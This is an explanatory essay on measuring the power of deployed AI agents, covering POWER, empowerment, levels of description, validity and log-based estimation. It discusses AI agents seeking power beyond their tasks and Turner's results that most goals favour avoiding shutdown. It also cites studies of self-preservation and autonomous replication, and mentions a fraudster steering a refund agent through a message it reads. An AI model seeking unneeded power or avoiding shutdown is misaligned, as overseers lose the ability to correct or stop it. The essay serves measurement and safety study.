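# Choosing the level of description when measuring the power of deployed AI agents

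## Power, power-seeking and levels of description

An AI agent is a software system that works towards an objective by taking actions in some environment, without a person choosing each step. Firms connect such agents to document stores, code repositories and payment systems, which raises the question of how much power the agents have. The answer depends on what the evaluator counts as an action and as an outcome, and this choice can reverse a ranking of agents. For example, an agent that edits thousands of files but handles no money may rank above or below one that changes nothing on any computer but influences the people who set a budget.

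### Power and power-seeking

In this field, an agent's power is its ability to achieve many possible goals, whether or not it uses that ability. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to money, which gives power because it helps with most goals, and to physical restraints, which reduce power because they make most goals harder to reach. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defines power as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes, so an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over them.

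In Tarsney's simplest comparison, one position gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent produce every distribution the other allows and at least one more. This comparison cannot rank a person with the key to a library against a person with the key to a workshop, because neither set of possibilities contains the other. Looser definitions do not remove the difficulty, because Tarsney proves that any notion of power that agents with most goals would have reason to pursue leaves some options unranked. To rank all agents in a single list, someone therefore has to choose an extra ingredient, such as a weighting of goals or a common unit like dollars.

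Power-seeking is a tendency to try to gain or keep more power than the task needs. A backup program with administrator rights over a whole network has a good deal of power but no tendency to seek more. An agent in a sealed test environment that keeps asking for rights its task does not require is seeking power, even though it has almost none. Evidence of power comes from working out what would happen if the agent acted in various ways, while evidence of power-seeking comes from observing which of those actions it chooses, especially when the task does not need the extra power.

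The technical literature uses some of these words differently. Turner and colleagues borrow from philosophy the label "dispositional" for the view that power is an ability, which is awkward if one also wants to call power-seeking a disposition. They also say that one action seeks more power than another whenever it leads, on average, to states with at least as much power. By that definition an agent that accepts the password it needs for its job takes a power-seeking action. A single action of this sort is weak evidence about the agent's tendencies. (The theorem in the paper's title, which Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extended beyond optimal decision-makers, uses the relative definition.)

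Benchmark scores measure capability rather than power. They record how often an agent reaches goals that a designer chose in advance. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, object that such tests cover only a few end goals or milestones, so evaluators can overlook an agent that pursues something else. They also found that a goal-free measure of an agent's influence correlated strongly with average task performance, so capability and power are related. But within one game or test website, every agent can take the same actions, while deployed agents differ in what they can access. A very capable model with read-only access to one folder can therefore have less power than a simple script with the master password.

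### What a deployed agent consists of

A deployed agent is a model together with its software wrapper, tools, credentials and standing instructions, running on real systems. For most current agents the model is a language model, a trained program that turns input text into output text. The wrapper passes text to the model and runs the commands the model returns. Tools are the programs the model can call, such as a web browser or a database client. Credentials are the passwords and keys that give the agent access to other systems, and standing instructions are the text the model receives before every task. Tarsney makes the same division. He remarks that present-day language models are not particularly agentic on their own, but behave as agents inside a larger system in which a user supplies an objective, the model makes a plan, and software carries out the plan and updates it with feedback.

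Power is a property of the whole assembly because every part of it affects what can happen next. Song and colleagues write the agent's policy (the rule by which it picks actions) as depending on both the model and the prompt, which includes memories and written-out reasoning, so the same model can pick different actions under different instructions. Credentials determine what a chosen action does. A command to delete a database has no effect from an account without deletion rights but a large effect from an administrator's account, even though the model produces identical text in both cases. A claim about a model's power that doesn't describe its deployment therefore leaves out much of what determines that power. A measurement of a deployed agent may also become outdated as soon as an administrator grants or revokes a key.

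### Levels of description

A level of description is the set of variables in which one records actions and outcomes. The philosopher Luciano Floridi made this idea precise. Floridi (2008), *The Method of Levels of Abstraction*, defends it as a general method for philosophy, and his *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test* briefly sets out the definitions. A typed variable is a name plus the set of values it may take. An observable is a typed variable together with a statement of which feature of the system it represents. If Peter records people's height in feet and Ann records it in metres, both may use a numeric variable called h, but they have two different observables. A level of abstraction is any finite, non-empty set of observables.

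The right set of variables depends on the purpose of the description. A driver needs only one variable for a traffic light, with the values red, amber and green, while an engineer building the light needs wavelengths. Floridi says the main benefit of the method is that stating the level settles from the outset which questions one can meaningfully ask and, in principle, answer. He also thinks it protects against errors caused by shifting between levels in the middle of an argument.

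His chess example shows how much a poor choice of variables can hide. In it, an observer can record only which file (column) each piece stands on. A rook that moves along its file appears to stay where it is, a bishop looks the same as a rook moving sideways, and captures seem to happen at random, though the game is ordinary. Anyone who judged the rook's reach from this record would miss every move it made up and down the board. A second observer who records only the ranks (rows) would miss the sideways moves instead, and the two records together are enough to reconstruct the game.

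In *Levels*, List (2019) treats a level of description as a language together with the set of possible worlds that the language can distinguish. One level is higher than another when the lower-level facts determine the higher-level facts but not the reverse. For example, the molecular state of a flask of water determines whether the water is liquid, but a vast number of molecular states count as liquid water. An abstraction map similarly assigns each detailed state to one coarser state. In *Extending List's Levels*, Dewar, Fletcher and Hudetz modify List's formal framework to correct what they call minor defects.

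For deployed agents, four levels cover most of the claims that people make.

| Level | What one records as actions | What one records as outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level actions | keystrokes, tool calls, file writes | contents of files and screens |
| Software permissions | operations that a system lets the agent carry out directly | changes to accounts, data and machines |
| Compute and money | commitments of computing time or funds without a human's approval | machine-hours and dollars |
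| Economic and political influence | advice, offers, messages | decisions by people and institutions |

List's framework allows for levels that are not each built out of the one above, and the four rows of the table seem to be an example. A complete list of an agent's permissions need not determine how much money its owner lets it spend, and neither determines whether a minister will take its advice. An abstraction map exists only where the detailed record determines the coarser fact. A log of everything an agent typed contains the advice it gave, but not the minister's reasons or the competing advice the minister received, so it doesn't determine whether the minister will take the agent's advice.

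### Markov decision processes

The two formal measures of power that matter most for agents both apply to a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choice made of states, actions, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. In a board game with dice, for example, the positions on the board are the states, the legal moves are the actions, and the dice make the next position uncertain.

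An MDP normally also has a reward function, which assigns a number to each state and so encodes a goal. Turner and colleagues begin with a "rewardless" MDP because power concerns many goals at once. A discount rate, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. A reward t steps ahead has weight γ to the power t, so with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one.

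### POWER

Turner and colleagues write their measure in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V∗(s) − R(s) ]

- s is the state whose POWER one wants, and γ is the discount rate.
- R is a reward function, drawn at random from a distribution over possible goals that the analyst chooses. R(s) is the reward it attaches to s itself.
- V∗(s) is the optimal value of s: the largest discounted total of reward that any policy can expect to collect, starting from s, when the goal is R.
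- E is the average over all the goals in the distribution.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that. Rewards from the next step onwards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). The fraction in front is the inverse of that sum, so it makes the weights add up to 1 and turns the total into an average. Without it, the totals would tend to grow without limit as γ approached 1. POWER is therefore the average reward per step that an optimal agent could secure from the next step onwards, averaged again over goals.

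When rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a dead end, where the agent can only stay put, has a POWER of 1/2, the mean of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move to one other state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, because the larger of two draws averages 2/3. If the agent can choose among k states in which to stay forever, POWER is k/(k + 1), so each extra option adds less than the one before.

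These numbers depend on the distribution of goals. If the analyst puts all the weight on a goal that rewards only the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER of any state. Turner and colleagues address this by comparing two states under every reshuffling of the rewards among the states. If the first state's options include a copy of the second's, the first has higher POWER in at least as many reshufflings as the second does. This supports statements about most goals, but an analyst who reports a particular figure still has to choose a distribution and defend it.

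Another problem is that POWER assumes the agent follows the best possible policy. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that a person therefore has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues offer an amended version that uses the best policy the agent knows about. In their example, an environment has five final states. Three are easy to reach, and each of the other two requires one particular action out of an astronomical number. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2, one that knows how to reach the three easy states has 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five has 5/6. The amended version suits deployed agents better, because what an agent can find out depends on its model, memory and tools.

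### Empowerment

Empowerment comes from information theory. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into later states:

Empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

I(A; S′) = Σ p(a) · p(s′|a) · log₂[ p(s′|a) / p(s′) ]

A is the agent's action, or sequence of actions, from the current state s, and S′ is the state a fixed number of steps later. The term p(a) is the probability that the agent picks action a, p(s′|a) is the probability that state s′ follows that action, and p(s′) is the overall probability of s′ when the agent picks actions according to p(a). Σ sums over all actions and later states. The mutual information, I, measures how much better an observer can predict the later state after learning which action the agent took. "Max" means the largest value of I over all possible ways of choosing actions.

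When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, so eight reachable states give 3 bits. If every action leads to the same probability distribution over results, empowerment is zero, however many actions the agent has.

Empowerment is a maximum over all the ways an agent could act, so it does not depend on how the agent usually acts. Song and colleagues therefore use effective empowerment, the information that an agent's actions carry into later states under its actual behaviour, and estimate it from logs of what agents wrote and did. An agent that could pick any of eight files but always picks the same one has an empowerment of 3 bits and an effective empowerment of zero. Because effective empowerment reflects behaviour as well as ability, anyone who quotes it as a measure of power should say so.

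Empowerment has the practical advantage over POWER of requiring no distribution of goals. But it requires choosing how many steps to look ahead, and Turner and colleagues object that this choice is arbitrary. They construct a small environment in which a state's empowerment depends on whether that number is odd or even, so it never converges as the horizon grows. In another example, two states have equal empowerment at every horizon, although only one of them lets the agent control an early and a late reward independently. They concede that one could adjust empowerment to handle such cases.

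### What the formulas leave open

Both formulas take the states and actions as given, so neither determines which level an analyst should use. In an invented example, an agent must type one letter of the alphabet into a form field, which then locks permanently. The agent and the field stay the same, but the measured power depends on what the states record. If they record the letter, there are 26 possible results, and the agent has an empowerment of about 4.7 bits and, with the evenly spread rewards used above, a POWER of 26/27. If they record only whether the letter is a vowel, the figures are 1 bit and 2/3. If they record only that the field now contains a letter, the figures are 0 bits and 1/2.

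Leaving the letters out of the states also changes the distribution of goals used to calculate POWER. A goal assigns a number to each state, so the distribution no longer includes any goal that depends on a particular letter.

### Agents A, B and C

Three invented agents will serve as running examples. Every number about them is invented.

- Agent A may write to any one of 1,024 draft files.
- Agent B approves or refuses one payment of up to $5,000 each working day, 250 days a year.
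- Agent C has no write or payment rights. It recommends option X or option Y to a committee that allots a budget of $10 million.

These descriptions don't specify a model, and one model could drive all three agents. They also don't specify how often the committee takes C's advice, which can only be learned by studying the committee.

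## Matching the level to the claim

An analyst measuring POWER or empowerment has to choose the states, actions and time period, and should choose them to fit the claim the measurement is meant to support. "This agent could wipe our customer records" is a claim about files and accounts, while "this agent decides what we buy" is about purchasing. A figure that supports one may be irrelevant to the other.

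### Construct validity

In the social sciences, construct validity is the degree to which a number measures what people use it to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought the idea to computing in *Measurement and Fairness*. They separate a construct, such as teacher effectiveness, which nobody can observe directly, from its operationalisation, the procedure that produces a number for it from things people can observe. One of their examples is software that American healthcare providers use to choose patients for extra care. Its designers used care costs as a stand-in for care needs. But costs also depend on how easily a patient can get care, so a model can predict costs accurately and still choose the wrong patients. Black and white patients with similar needs had very different costs, and only 18% of the patients whom one such model picked out were Black.

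A count of permissions has a similar weakness as a measure of the harm an agent could do. An agent that can read 300 public folders has a higher count than one with three permissions, even if one of those three lets it change the payroll.

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and list seven kinds of evidence for it. For a measure of power, the evaluator would ask whether the numbers look plausible (face validity), whether they cover everything the claim is about (content validity), whether they match other, well-tested measures of power (convergent validity), and whether they are tracking something else instead (discriminant validity). For example, a "power" score that rises and falls exactly with success on tasks is probably measuring capability. The other three kinds concern whether the numbers predict related facts that were not used to compute them, whether they fit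 what people already have reason to believe about power, and what happens when people act on them.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide measurement into four levels: a loose background concept, an explicit definition tied to observable things, the instruments, and the resulting measurements. For an agent, the background concept is everything people mean by "powerful". The definition might be "the most money the agent could send out of the company in one day", the instrument might be a test on a copy of the payment system, and the measurement would be a sum in dollars. Keeping the definition separate from the instrument lets the company's accountants dispute the definition without reading any code. Wallach and colleagues add that an instrument valid in one context needs to be checked again in the next. *AgentStripes* (2026), which grades the maturity of AI agents, makes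 the related point that evaluators have to validate the interpretation and intended uses of a grade, rather than the score itself.

Research on agents often falls short of these standards. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) criticizes researchers for treating several scoring methods as interchangeable measures of a single "success". An agent can complete a customer's task while breaking company policy, and whether it should have committed to an action is a separate question. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of properties such as self-preservation and autonomous replication. They judged whether each study measured the property it named, covered that property's full range and gave results that would hold in real deployments. No study scored high on the last criterion, and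 they suspect that no responsible experiment could do so for the most dangerous properties.

### Five choices, in order

An evaluator can find the right level by making five choices.

1. Write the claim as one sentence that names the agent and the people or systems it affects.
2. List the outcome variables that the sentence mentions, such as file contents, account rights, dollars or decisions. These fix the level.
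3. Set the time horizon.
4. Set the comparison, which may be the agent removed, another agent or person in its place, or one of its permissions withdrawn.
5. State whether the claim concerns what the agent is able to do or what it actually does.

The evaluator should name the outcome before setting a deadline, because a sensible deadline depends on the outcome. If the variables in a claim belong to two levels, as in "this agent threatens our data and our finances", the evaluator should split it into two claims and measure them separately.

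Changing the time horizon alone can reverse which of two agents has more POWER. In an invented example, agent P can choose among three temporary positions at its next step, all of which lead to the same dead end. Agent Q has no choice at its next step, but after that it can settle permanently in any of three positions. If rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount rate, P's POWER is (1 − γ) × 3/4 + γ × 1/2 and Q's is (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4. P ranks first when γ is below 1/2, and Q ranks first when it is above 1/2. Turner gives a case in which the discount rate also changes which behaviour is optimal. In a small environment with three possible courses, one course is best for (3 − γ)/6 of reward functions drawn from the same uniform distribution, which is nearly half of them when γ is close to 0 and about a third when it is close to 1. If every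 reward is instead either 0 or 1 with equal chance, the share is 10/24, so the distribution of goals matters too.

The choice of comparison matters as much as the level of description. Suppose an agent pays 200 invoices a day (these figures are invented). If the company removed it and nobody took over, 200 fewer invoices would be paid. This comparison suits a claim about how much the company depends on having the work done. If an older script replaced the agent and paid 190, the difference would be only 10, which suits a claim about what this particular agent adds. If the company withdrew the agent's payment permission, and the agent then persuaded a clerk to pay 120 of the invoices, the difference would be 80, which suits a claim about how well the safeguard works.

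The evidence to collect depends on whether a claim concerns ability or use. Logs of ordinary work can show actual use, but a test of ability has to push the agent towards its limits with many goals and prompts. Findings about an agent's tendencies can depend heavily on how one tests for them. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compared the preferences of five models over 15 outcomes under different measuring instruments. A coefficient, where 1 is the best possible value, showed how well each result would hold under a different instrument. It ranged from 0.000 to 0.894, and only four outcomes reached 0.50. One outcome, whether a model would rather keep or lose human oversight, passed the 0.80 that measurement specialists conventionally require for decisions about individual cases.

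### Four claims worked through

The table applies the five choices to four claims. The figures are invented.

| Claim | Outcome variables | Horizon | Comparison | Ability or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A could overwrite any of our drafts today | contents of the draft files | end of the day | A's write permission withdrawn | ability |
| Model M is more capable than model N at our help desk | requests resolved, rules broken | one request | N in M's place, everything else the same | use, under test conditions |
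| The refund agent could cost us at most $48,000 before anyone intervened | dollars paid out | until someone stops it | agent removed | ability |
| Agent C has shaped the committee's budgets for years | budget decisions | several years | no adviser, or a different one | use |

The claim about agent A is only about files, so the evaluator can work with low-level actions and permissions. It doesn't matter whether A has ever overwritten a draft. If the claim were that A could disrupt the company's work, the evaluator would also need to know who relies on the drafts.

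The help-desk claim is about capability in one environment. The two models need the same wrapper, tools and credentials, or the comparison will mix the models' skill with their access. They also need repeated runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that runs of the same agent diverged within the first 1% of their length, even when the model was set to choose its words as predictably as possible. In one pair of runs, a slight difference in reasoning at the 94th token (a word or piece of a word) led to different strategies and opposite outcomes. A win for model M doesn't show that M would have more power once deployed. Even the narrower inference from a test score to success with real customers needs its own check, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) discusses as predictive criterion validity.

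For the refund agent, the horizon depends on how often someone checks the account. Suppose the agent can issue 40 refunds an hour of up to $200 each, and someone checks every six hours. The largest loss is 40 × 200 × 6 = $48,000. If nobody checks for 14 hours overnight, it is $112,000 for the same agent. The agent's average behaviour doesn't affect these figures. The evaluator also shouldn't rely on the agent not knowing how to do the most damage, because a fraudster could supply that knowledge in a message the agent reads.

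Testing the claim about agent C means comparing the committee's decisions with those it would have made without C, which nobody can observe directly. The committee could follow all of C's recommendations without C having any influence, if it would have chosen the same options anyway. Over several years, C might also change which options the committee considers, and a record of individual votes would not show this.

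### How the list of outcomes can reverse a result

The choice of outcome variables can reverse a finding. For example, an agent might have to settle permanently into one of four outcomes, where it is off in one and on in the other three. Suppose each outcome's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, and ties never occur. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so 3/4 of reward functions favour staying on. This is a small instance of a general result by Turner and colleagues, who prove that when an agent maximises its long-run average reward, most reward functions lead it to avoid any particular dead end, provided it has at least two other places to settle.

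Suppose the agent writes a log message as it shuts down and can choose among five wordings. If the evaluator counts each wording as a separate outcome, there are eight outcomes, and only 3/8 of reward functions favour staying on. Most now favour shutdown, although the only change is the log message.

The POWER ranking reverses as well. With evenly spread rewards, an agent committed to staying on has a POWER of 3/4 in both descriptions, while an agent committed to shutting down has 1/2 if the message doesn't count and 5/6 if it does. The theorems of Turner and colleagues hold in both cases. But when the message counts, the five "off" outcomes include a copy of the three "on" outcomes, so the theorems predict a tendency towards shutdown instead of a tendency to avoid it.

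If rewards must ignore the log message, all five versions of "off" have the same reward. There are four independent draws again, so the share returns to 3/4. Some theorems in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) use a condition of this form, in which all outcomes in a group have the same reward and rewards are independent and identically distributed across groups. An evaluator who writes down such a grouping states which differences count.

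The result also depends on who picks the wording. If one of the five messages is picked at random, with equal chances, an agent that shuts down can expect only the average of the five rewards, which is rarely very high. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, staying on is then the better choice for 85% of reward functions, a larger share than in the original description.

Tarsney's account of power depends on the list of outcomes in the same way. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals by a probability distribution that is impartial between outcomes, so that swapping the utilities of any two leaves the probabilities unchanged. Impartiality among four outcomes differs from impartiality among eight, so an evaluator has to settle the list before "most" has a definite meaning.

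### The dispute between ofer and Turner

The commenter ofer raised this problem as an objection to POWER. In the example, a student records every action in a blog that nobody reads, and the analyst includes the blog in the state. Because the blog entries differ, no two histories ever lead to the same state, and the graph of states becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, every state then has the same POWER, whether the student's position is good or bad. ofer concluded that POWER depends on arbitrary choices about how to define the states.

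Turner replied in a post, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. An agent in training receives observations in one encoding, such as the possible screens of the video game Pac-Man, and produces actions in another, such as numbers sent to the controls. If the next observation depends only on the current one and the action, these encodings and the workings of the game together determine the MDP. Turner argues that a critic who says the screen on which a ghost has caught Pac-Man is really an astronomical number of different states is making a factual claim about the encoding, and that the claim is false. If it were true, someone could in theory write reward functions that tell those states apart.

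Another commenter, Adam, objected that the subjectivity has only moved to the choice of encoding. If Pac-Man is described with just three states (the start, death by ghost, and survival), avoiding the ghost no longer counts as seeking more power than running into it. Adam did expect practical pressures to narrow the choice, since too few states make an agent play badly and too many make the model unwieldy. Turner agreed that there is no single correct encoding, but claimed that the theory gives a definite prediction once someone specifies both an encoding and a distribution of goals. Turner thought it plausible, but did not claim, that realistic encodings would give much the same predictions.

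Then ofer proposed adding to any environment a device that logs every action and does nothing else. Turner conceded that if rewards are independent across all the logged states, the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears. But it remains under the original model's rewards, which ignore the log. Turner expects the goals people give agents to have roughly this structure. It made no sense to ofer that such a tiny part of the environment could affect what most goals favour, and ofer preferred to give simpler goals more weight.

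The arithmetic of the log message is consistent with both positions, because rewards on all eight outcomes give 3/8 and rewards that ignore the message give 3/4. The remaining dispute is about which goals are typical, which we can't determine from an agent's encodings.

### Language models with tools

Turner's reply works best for an agent with one fixed set of screens and controls, such as a Pac-Man player. For a language model with tools, the input is its context window, the text it can take into account at once. This usually includes the agent's own earlier messages and tool calls, so the encoding already contains something very close to ofer's log. If the wrapper keeps the whole record and the agent can always write more, different sequences of actions never lead to the same input, and POWER with independent, identically distributed rewards is the same everywhere.

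Turner also accepts that POWER does not vary for a chatbot whose state is just the text of a conversation. If an operator can end the session, some branches of the tree of possible conversations stop early and POWER varies again. But a model whose states contain only text is of little use to a bank that wants to know what the agent could do to its accounts.

The context window is also an incomplete record of the world. It can contain the same text whether an account is full or empty, so the agent's next observation depends on facts outside the window. Turner thinks the argument extends to environments the agent only partly observes. Even so, an analyst would have to decide how finely to describe the hidden facts, and the encoding doesn't help with that decision.

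The wrapper, also called a harness, adds a further choice. *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (2026) measures how much an agent's beliefs differ under different wrappers. This measure cannot fall to zero if two wrappers give the agent entirely different information about its constraints. *AgentFlow* (2026) describes a program in which even the list of available actions depends on where one draws the system's boundary. ResearchAgent can search the web and hand work to OpsAgent, which can send emails if the program's approval rule allows it. The two agents share stored memory. ResearchAgent itself has no email tool, but the pair can send an email. Conventional code analysis can miss these connections because they come from the agent framework rather than from ordinary function calls.

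Turner's reply still shows that what a deployed agent's input can distinguish is a matter of fact and limits what the agent can aim for. An agent that never sees account balances cannot use them to guide its actions, though it can still empty an account. An evaluator therefore needs the encodings to judge the agent's ability, but should take the outcome variables from the claim.

### Agency and reference frames

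In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that even whether a system is an agent depends on how it is described. By the definition they use, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer must make a separate commitment to judge each of these conditions.

- The boundary of a learning program may include its random number generator or leave it outside.
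- The same system can appear as the source of its actions under one choice of causal variables and not under another.
- A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° fits the goal "set the room to 20°", so the observer needs a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones.
- The observer must also decide which changes in output count as adaptation.

They call these four commitments together a reference frame.

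Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and they offer neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a proof. They also leave open how to choose a frame, although they mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that treating some systems as agents is useful. Their description of the choices as arbitrary is the most contestable part. Speed also depends on a reference frame, but a police officer with a speed camera can easily choose the road as the frame. An observer's purpose can rule out most frames, even if it does not leave exactly one.

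The argument is about agency, so it doesn't automatically apply to power. Its point about boundaries applies most directly, because an evaluator has to say which system the power belongs to. In the email program, if the boundary includes only ResearchAgent, the system can get an email sent only through another agent. If the boundary includes both agents, sending an email is one of the system's own actions, subject to approval. The comparison usually determines the boundary, because whatever the evaluator imagines removing or replacing lies inside it. Both agents are inside if a company asks what would change if it uninstalled the program, but only ResearchAgent is inside if the company asks whether a different model would do the research better.

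## Measuring power over low-level actions

The most detailed way to measure an agent's power is to record its individual actions, such as file writes, clicks and tool calls, and what they change in files and on screens. Empowerment, the most information an agent's actions can carry into later states, suits this level because it needs no list of goals. An evaluator who knows the result of every possible action can calculate empowerment exactly, while one who has only logs of the agent's actions can estimate effective empowerment, which reflects the agent's actual behavior.

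### Exact values for agents A, B and C

If the result of every action is certain, each agent's one-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results it can produce. One step is a single write for A, a single payment decision for B and a single recommendation for C.

| Agent (invented) | What the evaluator records | Possible results | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | which draft file it wrote to | 1,024 | 10 bits |
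| B | payment approved or refused | 2 | 1 bit |
| C | option X or option Y recommended | 2 | 1 bit |

A comes first by a wide margin. But suppose B may also choose the payment amount, in whole dollars from 0 to 5,000, where 0 means refusal. B then has 5,001 possible results and about 12.3 bits, which puts it above A, although its spending limit hasn't changed. If the evaluator recorded the amount only in steps of $5, B would have 1,001 results and 9.97 bits, just below A. If B could pay to the nearest cent and the evaluator recorded the cents, B would have 18.9 bits.

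*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes the general form of this problem. For continuous quantities, the number of bits can depend on the resolution of the measurement, and may grow without limit if there is no noise, so the evaluator has to state a resolution. A's score is just as sensitive to the level of detail recorded. It counts only which file A wrote to, and would be far higher if the evaluator also recorded the new text.

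POWER ranks the agents in the same order. If each result is permanent and rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, B and C have a POWER of 2/3 when they choose between two options, A has 1,024/1,025, and B with whole-dollar amounts has 5,001/5,002. The last two values differ by less than 0.001, although the agents' empowerment differs by 2.3 bits. So a gap that looks large in bits can be a negligible difference in the reward an agent could expect.

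The one-step figures also don't account for differences in how long a step lasts. B makes one decision per working day, while A could write to many files in a minute.

The evaluator must also decide whether to count effects the agent can't perceive. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, treat empowerment as a measure of both an agent's control over its environment and its ability to sense that control. By their definition, deleting a file adds nothing to the empowerment of an agent that never looks at the folder again. That makes sense for an animal choosing where to go, but a company loses the file whether or not the agent notices. Song and colleagues instead define their version over the underlying states of the environment, although they still have to estimate it from what the agent observed.

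### Estimating effective empowerment from logs

Nobody has a complete table of actions and results for a real deployed agent. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which trained software assistants to increase a human player's control over a game, used effective empowerment because the researchers could sample how the players behaved, but not every way they might have behaved. Song and colleagues adapted this approach to language models in a four-step method called EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents).

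1. Collect triples from the logs: what the agent observed, the action it took, and something it observed later. The method picks the gap between the two observations at random. A gap of k steps has probability (1 − γ)γᵏ, so near observations come up more often than distant ones.
2. Turn the text into vectors. A pretrained language model converts each observation and action into a list of numbers, and a small trainable network compresses the list to 32 numbers. Texts with similar meanings should end up close together.
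3. Train two contrastive estimators, which learn by telling true pairs from false ones. Each receives a starting observation and a batch of 256 candidate later observations, only one of which really followed. Training raises the score of the true candidate and lowers the others. One estimator receives only the starting observation, and the other also receives the action.
4. Subtract the first estimator's score from the second's, and average over the log.

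Up to an error term, the trained scores approximate these quantities:

score without the action ≈ log₂[ p(o′|o) / p(o′) ]

score with the action ≈ log₂[ p(o′|o, a) / p(o′) ]

difference ≈ log₂[ p(o′|o, a) / p(o′|o) ]

Here o is the starting observation, a is the action and o′ is the later observation. The term p(o′), the overall frequency of the later observation, cancels in the subtraction. In an invented example, an agent on a home page clicks "sign in" a quarter of the time, and 80% of those clicks lead to the account page, while no other click leads there. The account page therefore follows the home page 20% of the time overall, but 80% of the time after "sign in", and the difference is log₂(0.8/0.2) = 2 bits for that pair. If all clicks were equally likely to lead to the account page, the difference would be zero.

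The error terms cancel only if they are equal on average, and Song and colleagues note that a limited number of candidates cannot guarantee this. The batch size also matters because a contrastive estimate of this type has a ceiling, the logarithm of the number of candidates, as Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*. With 256 candidates, the ceiling is 8 bits. EELMA subtracts raw scores, so the ceiling isn't a strict limit on its result, but it is a good reason not to trust this setup with an agent like A, at 10 bits. The average scores that Song and colleagues report for whole agents are much lower, mostly under 1 bit.

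The estimate also depends on the tasks in the log. EELMA measures what an action adds once the current observation is known, so it finds information only where the agent does different things in the same situation. Song and colleagues gave their agents many different goals and didn't pass the goals to the estimator. An agent on a given grid square moves left for some goals and up for others, and the score reflects how reliably these moves lead to different places. Logs from a deployed agent could give a low score simply because the agent's job never varies.

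### Many wordings for one state

The older way to estimate effective empowerment is to count how often each action in each state led to each later state, then compute the mutual information between actions and later states from those frequencies. This works if every state has a single label. But the text an agent reads may describe the same position as "the agent is at (1,2)" in one place and "located at x=1, y=2" in another, and a program that compares strings treats these as two states.

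The count can be too low or too high. If every description of the starting state is unique, the log contains only one action for each, so there are no alternatives to compare and the count is zero. If the starting descriptions repeat but the later ones are all unique, every action seems to have its own result, and the count is too high.

Song and colleagues tested this on two puzzles, a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves disks of different sizes between rods without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They had a small language model reword every state in both puzzles. The reference value comes from counting with the original labels. The table shows average effective empowerment in bits.

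| Method | Gridworld | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, original labels | 0.134 | 0.295 |
| Counting, varied wording | 0.011 | 0.082 |
| EELMA, original labels | 0.149 | 0.223 |
| EELMA, varied wording | 0.155 | 0.025 |

In the gridworld, rewording reduced the counting method's estimate by over 90% and hardly affected EELMA's. In the Tower of Hanoi, EELMA did worse than counting. Song and colleagues also report the root-mean-square error per state, and by that measure EELMA looks robust in both puzzles, with an error of only 0.127 bits for the reworded Tower of Hanoi. That is hard to reconcile with the average, which fell 0.27 bits short of the reference, because a root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the average shortfall unless the two calculations weight the states differently. EELMA seems to handle varied wording in the gridworld, but the evidence for the Tower of Hanoi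 is mixed. Song and colleagues suggest that the result depends on whether the rewording preserves the details of the state.

Asking a language model to estimate empowerment directly is unreliable. When Song and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the definition of empowerment, the observed transitions and scoring rules, its estimates were 10 to 25 times too high.

### Agreement with exact values

With the original labels, EELMA ranked individual states in much the same order as counting did. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other, was between 0.80 and 0.94 across three gridworld layouts and the Tower of Hanoi.

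The gridworld results are also intuitive. An agent boxed into two squares had very low empowerment, one with an open route had more, and one that could push the boxes had the most. In the Tower of Hanoi, positions with the disks spread over several rods scored higher than positions with all the disks on one rod, because spreading the disks allows more moves.

When Song and colleagues removed the agents' instruction to reason step by step, effective empowerment also fell sharply, from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. As they added boxes or disks, the agents' effective empowerment fell further below the maximum the puzzle allowed, and their rewards fell with it.

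There is a theoretical reason to expect effective empowerment to rise and fall with success. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves that, over a long horizon, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on average reward, and Song and colleagues adapt the proof to language models. The proof assumes that rewards are spread evenly over all states, that the agent can reach every state, and that it chooses actions with probability proportional to an exponential of the reward they bring.

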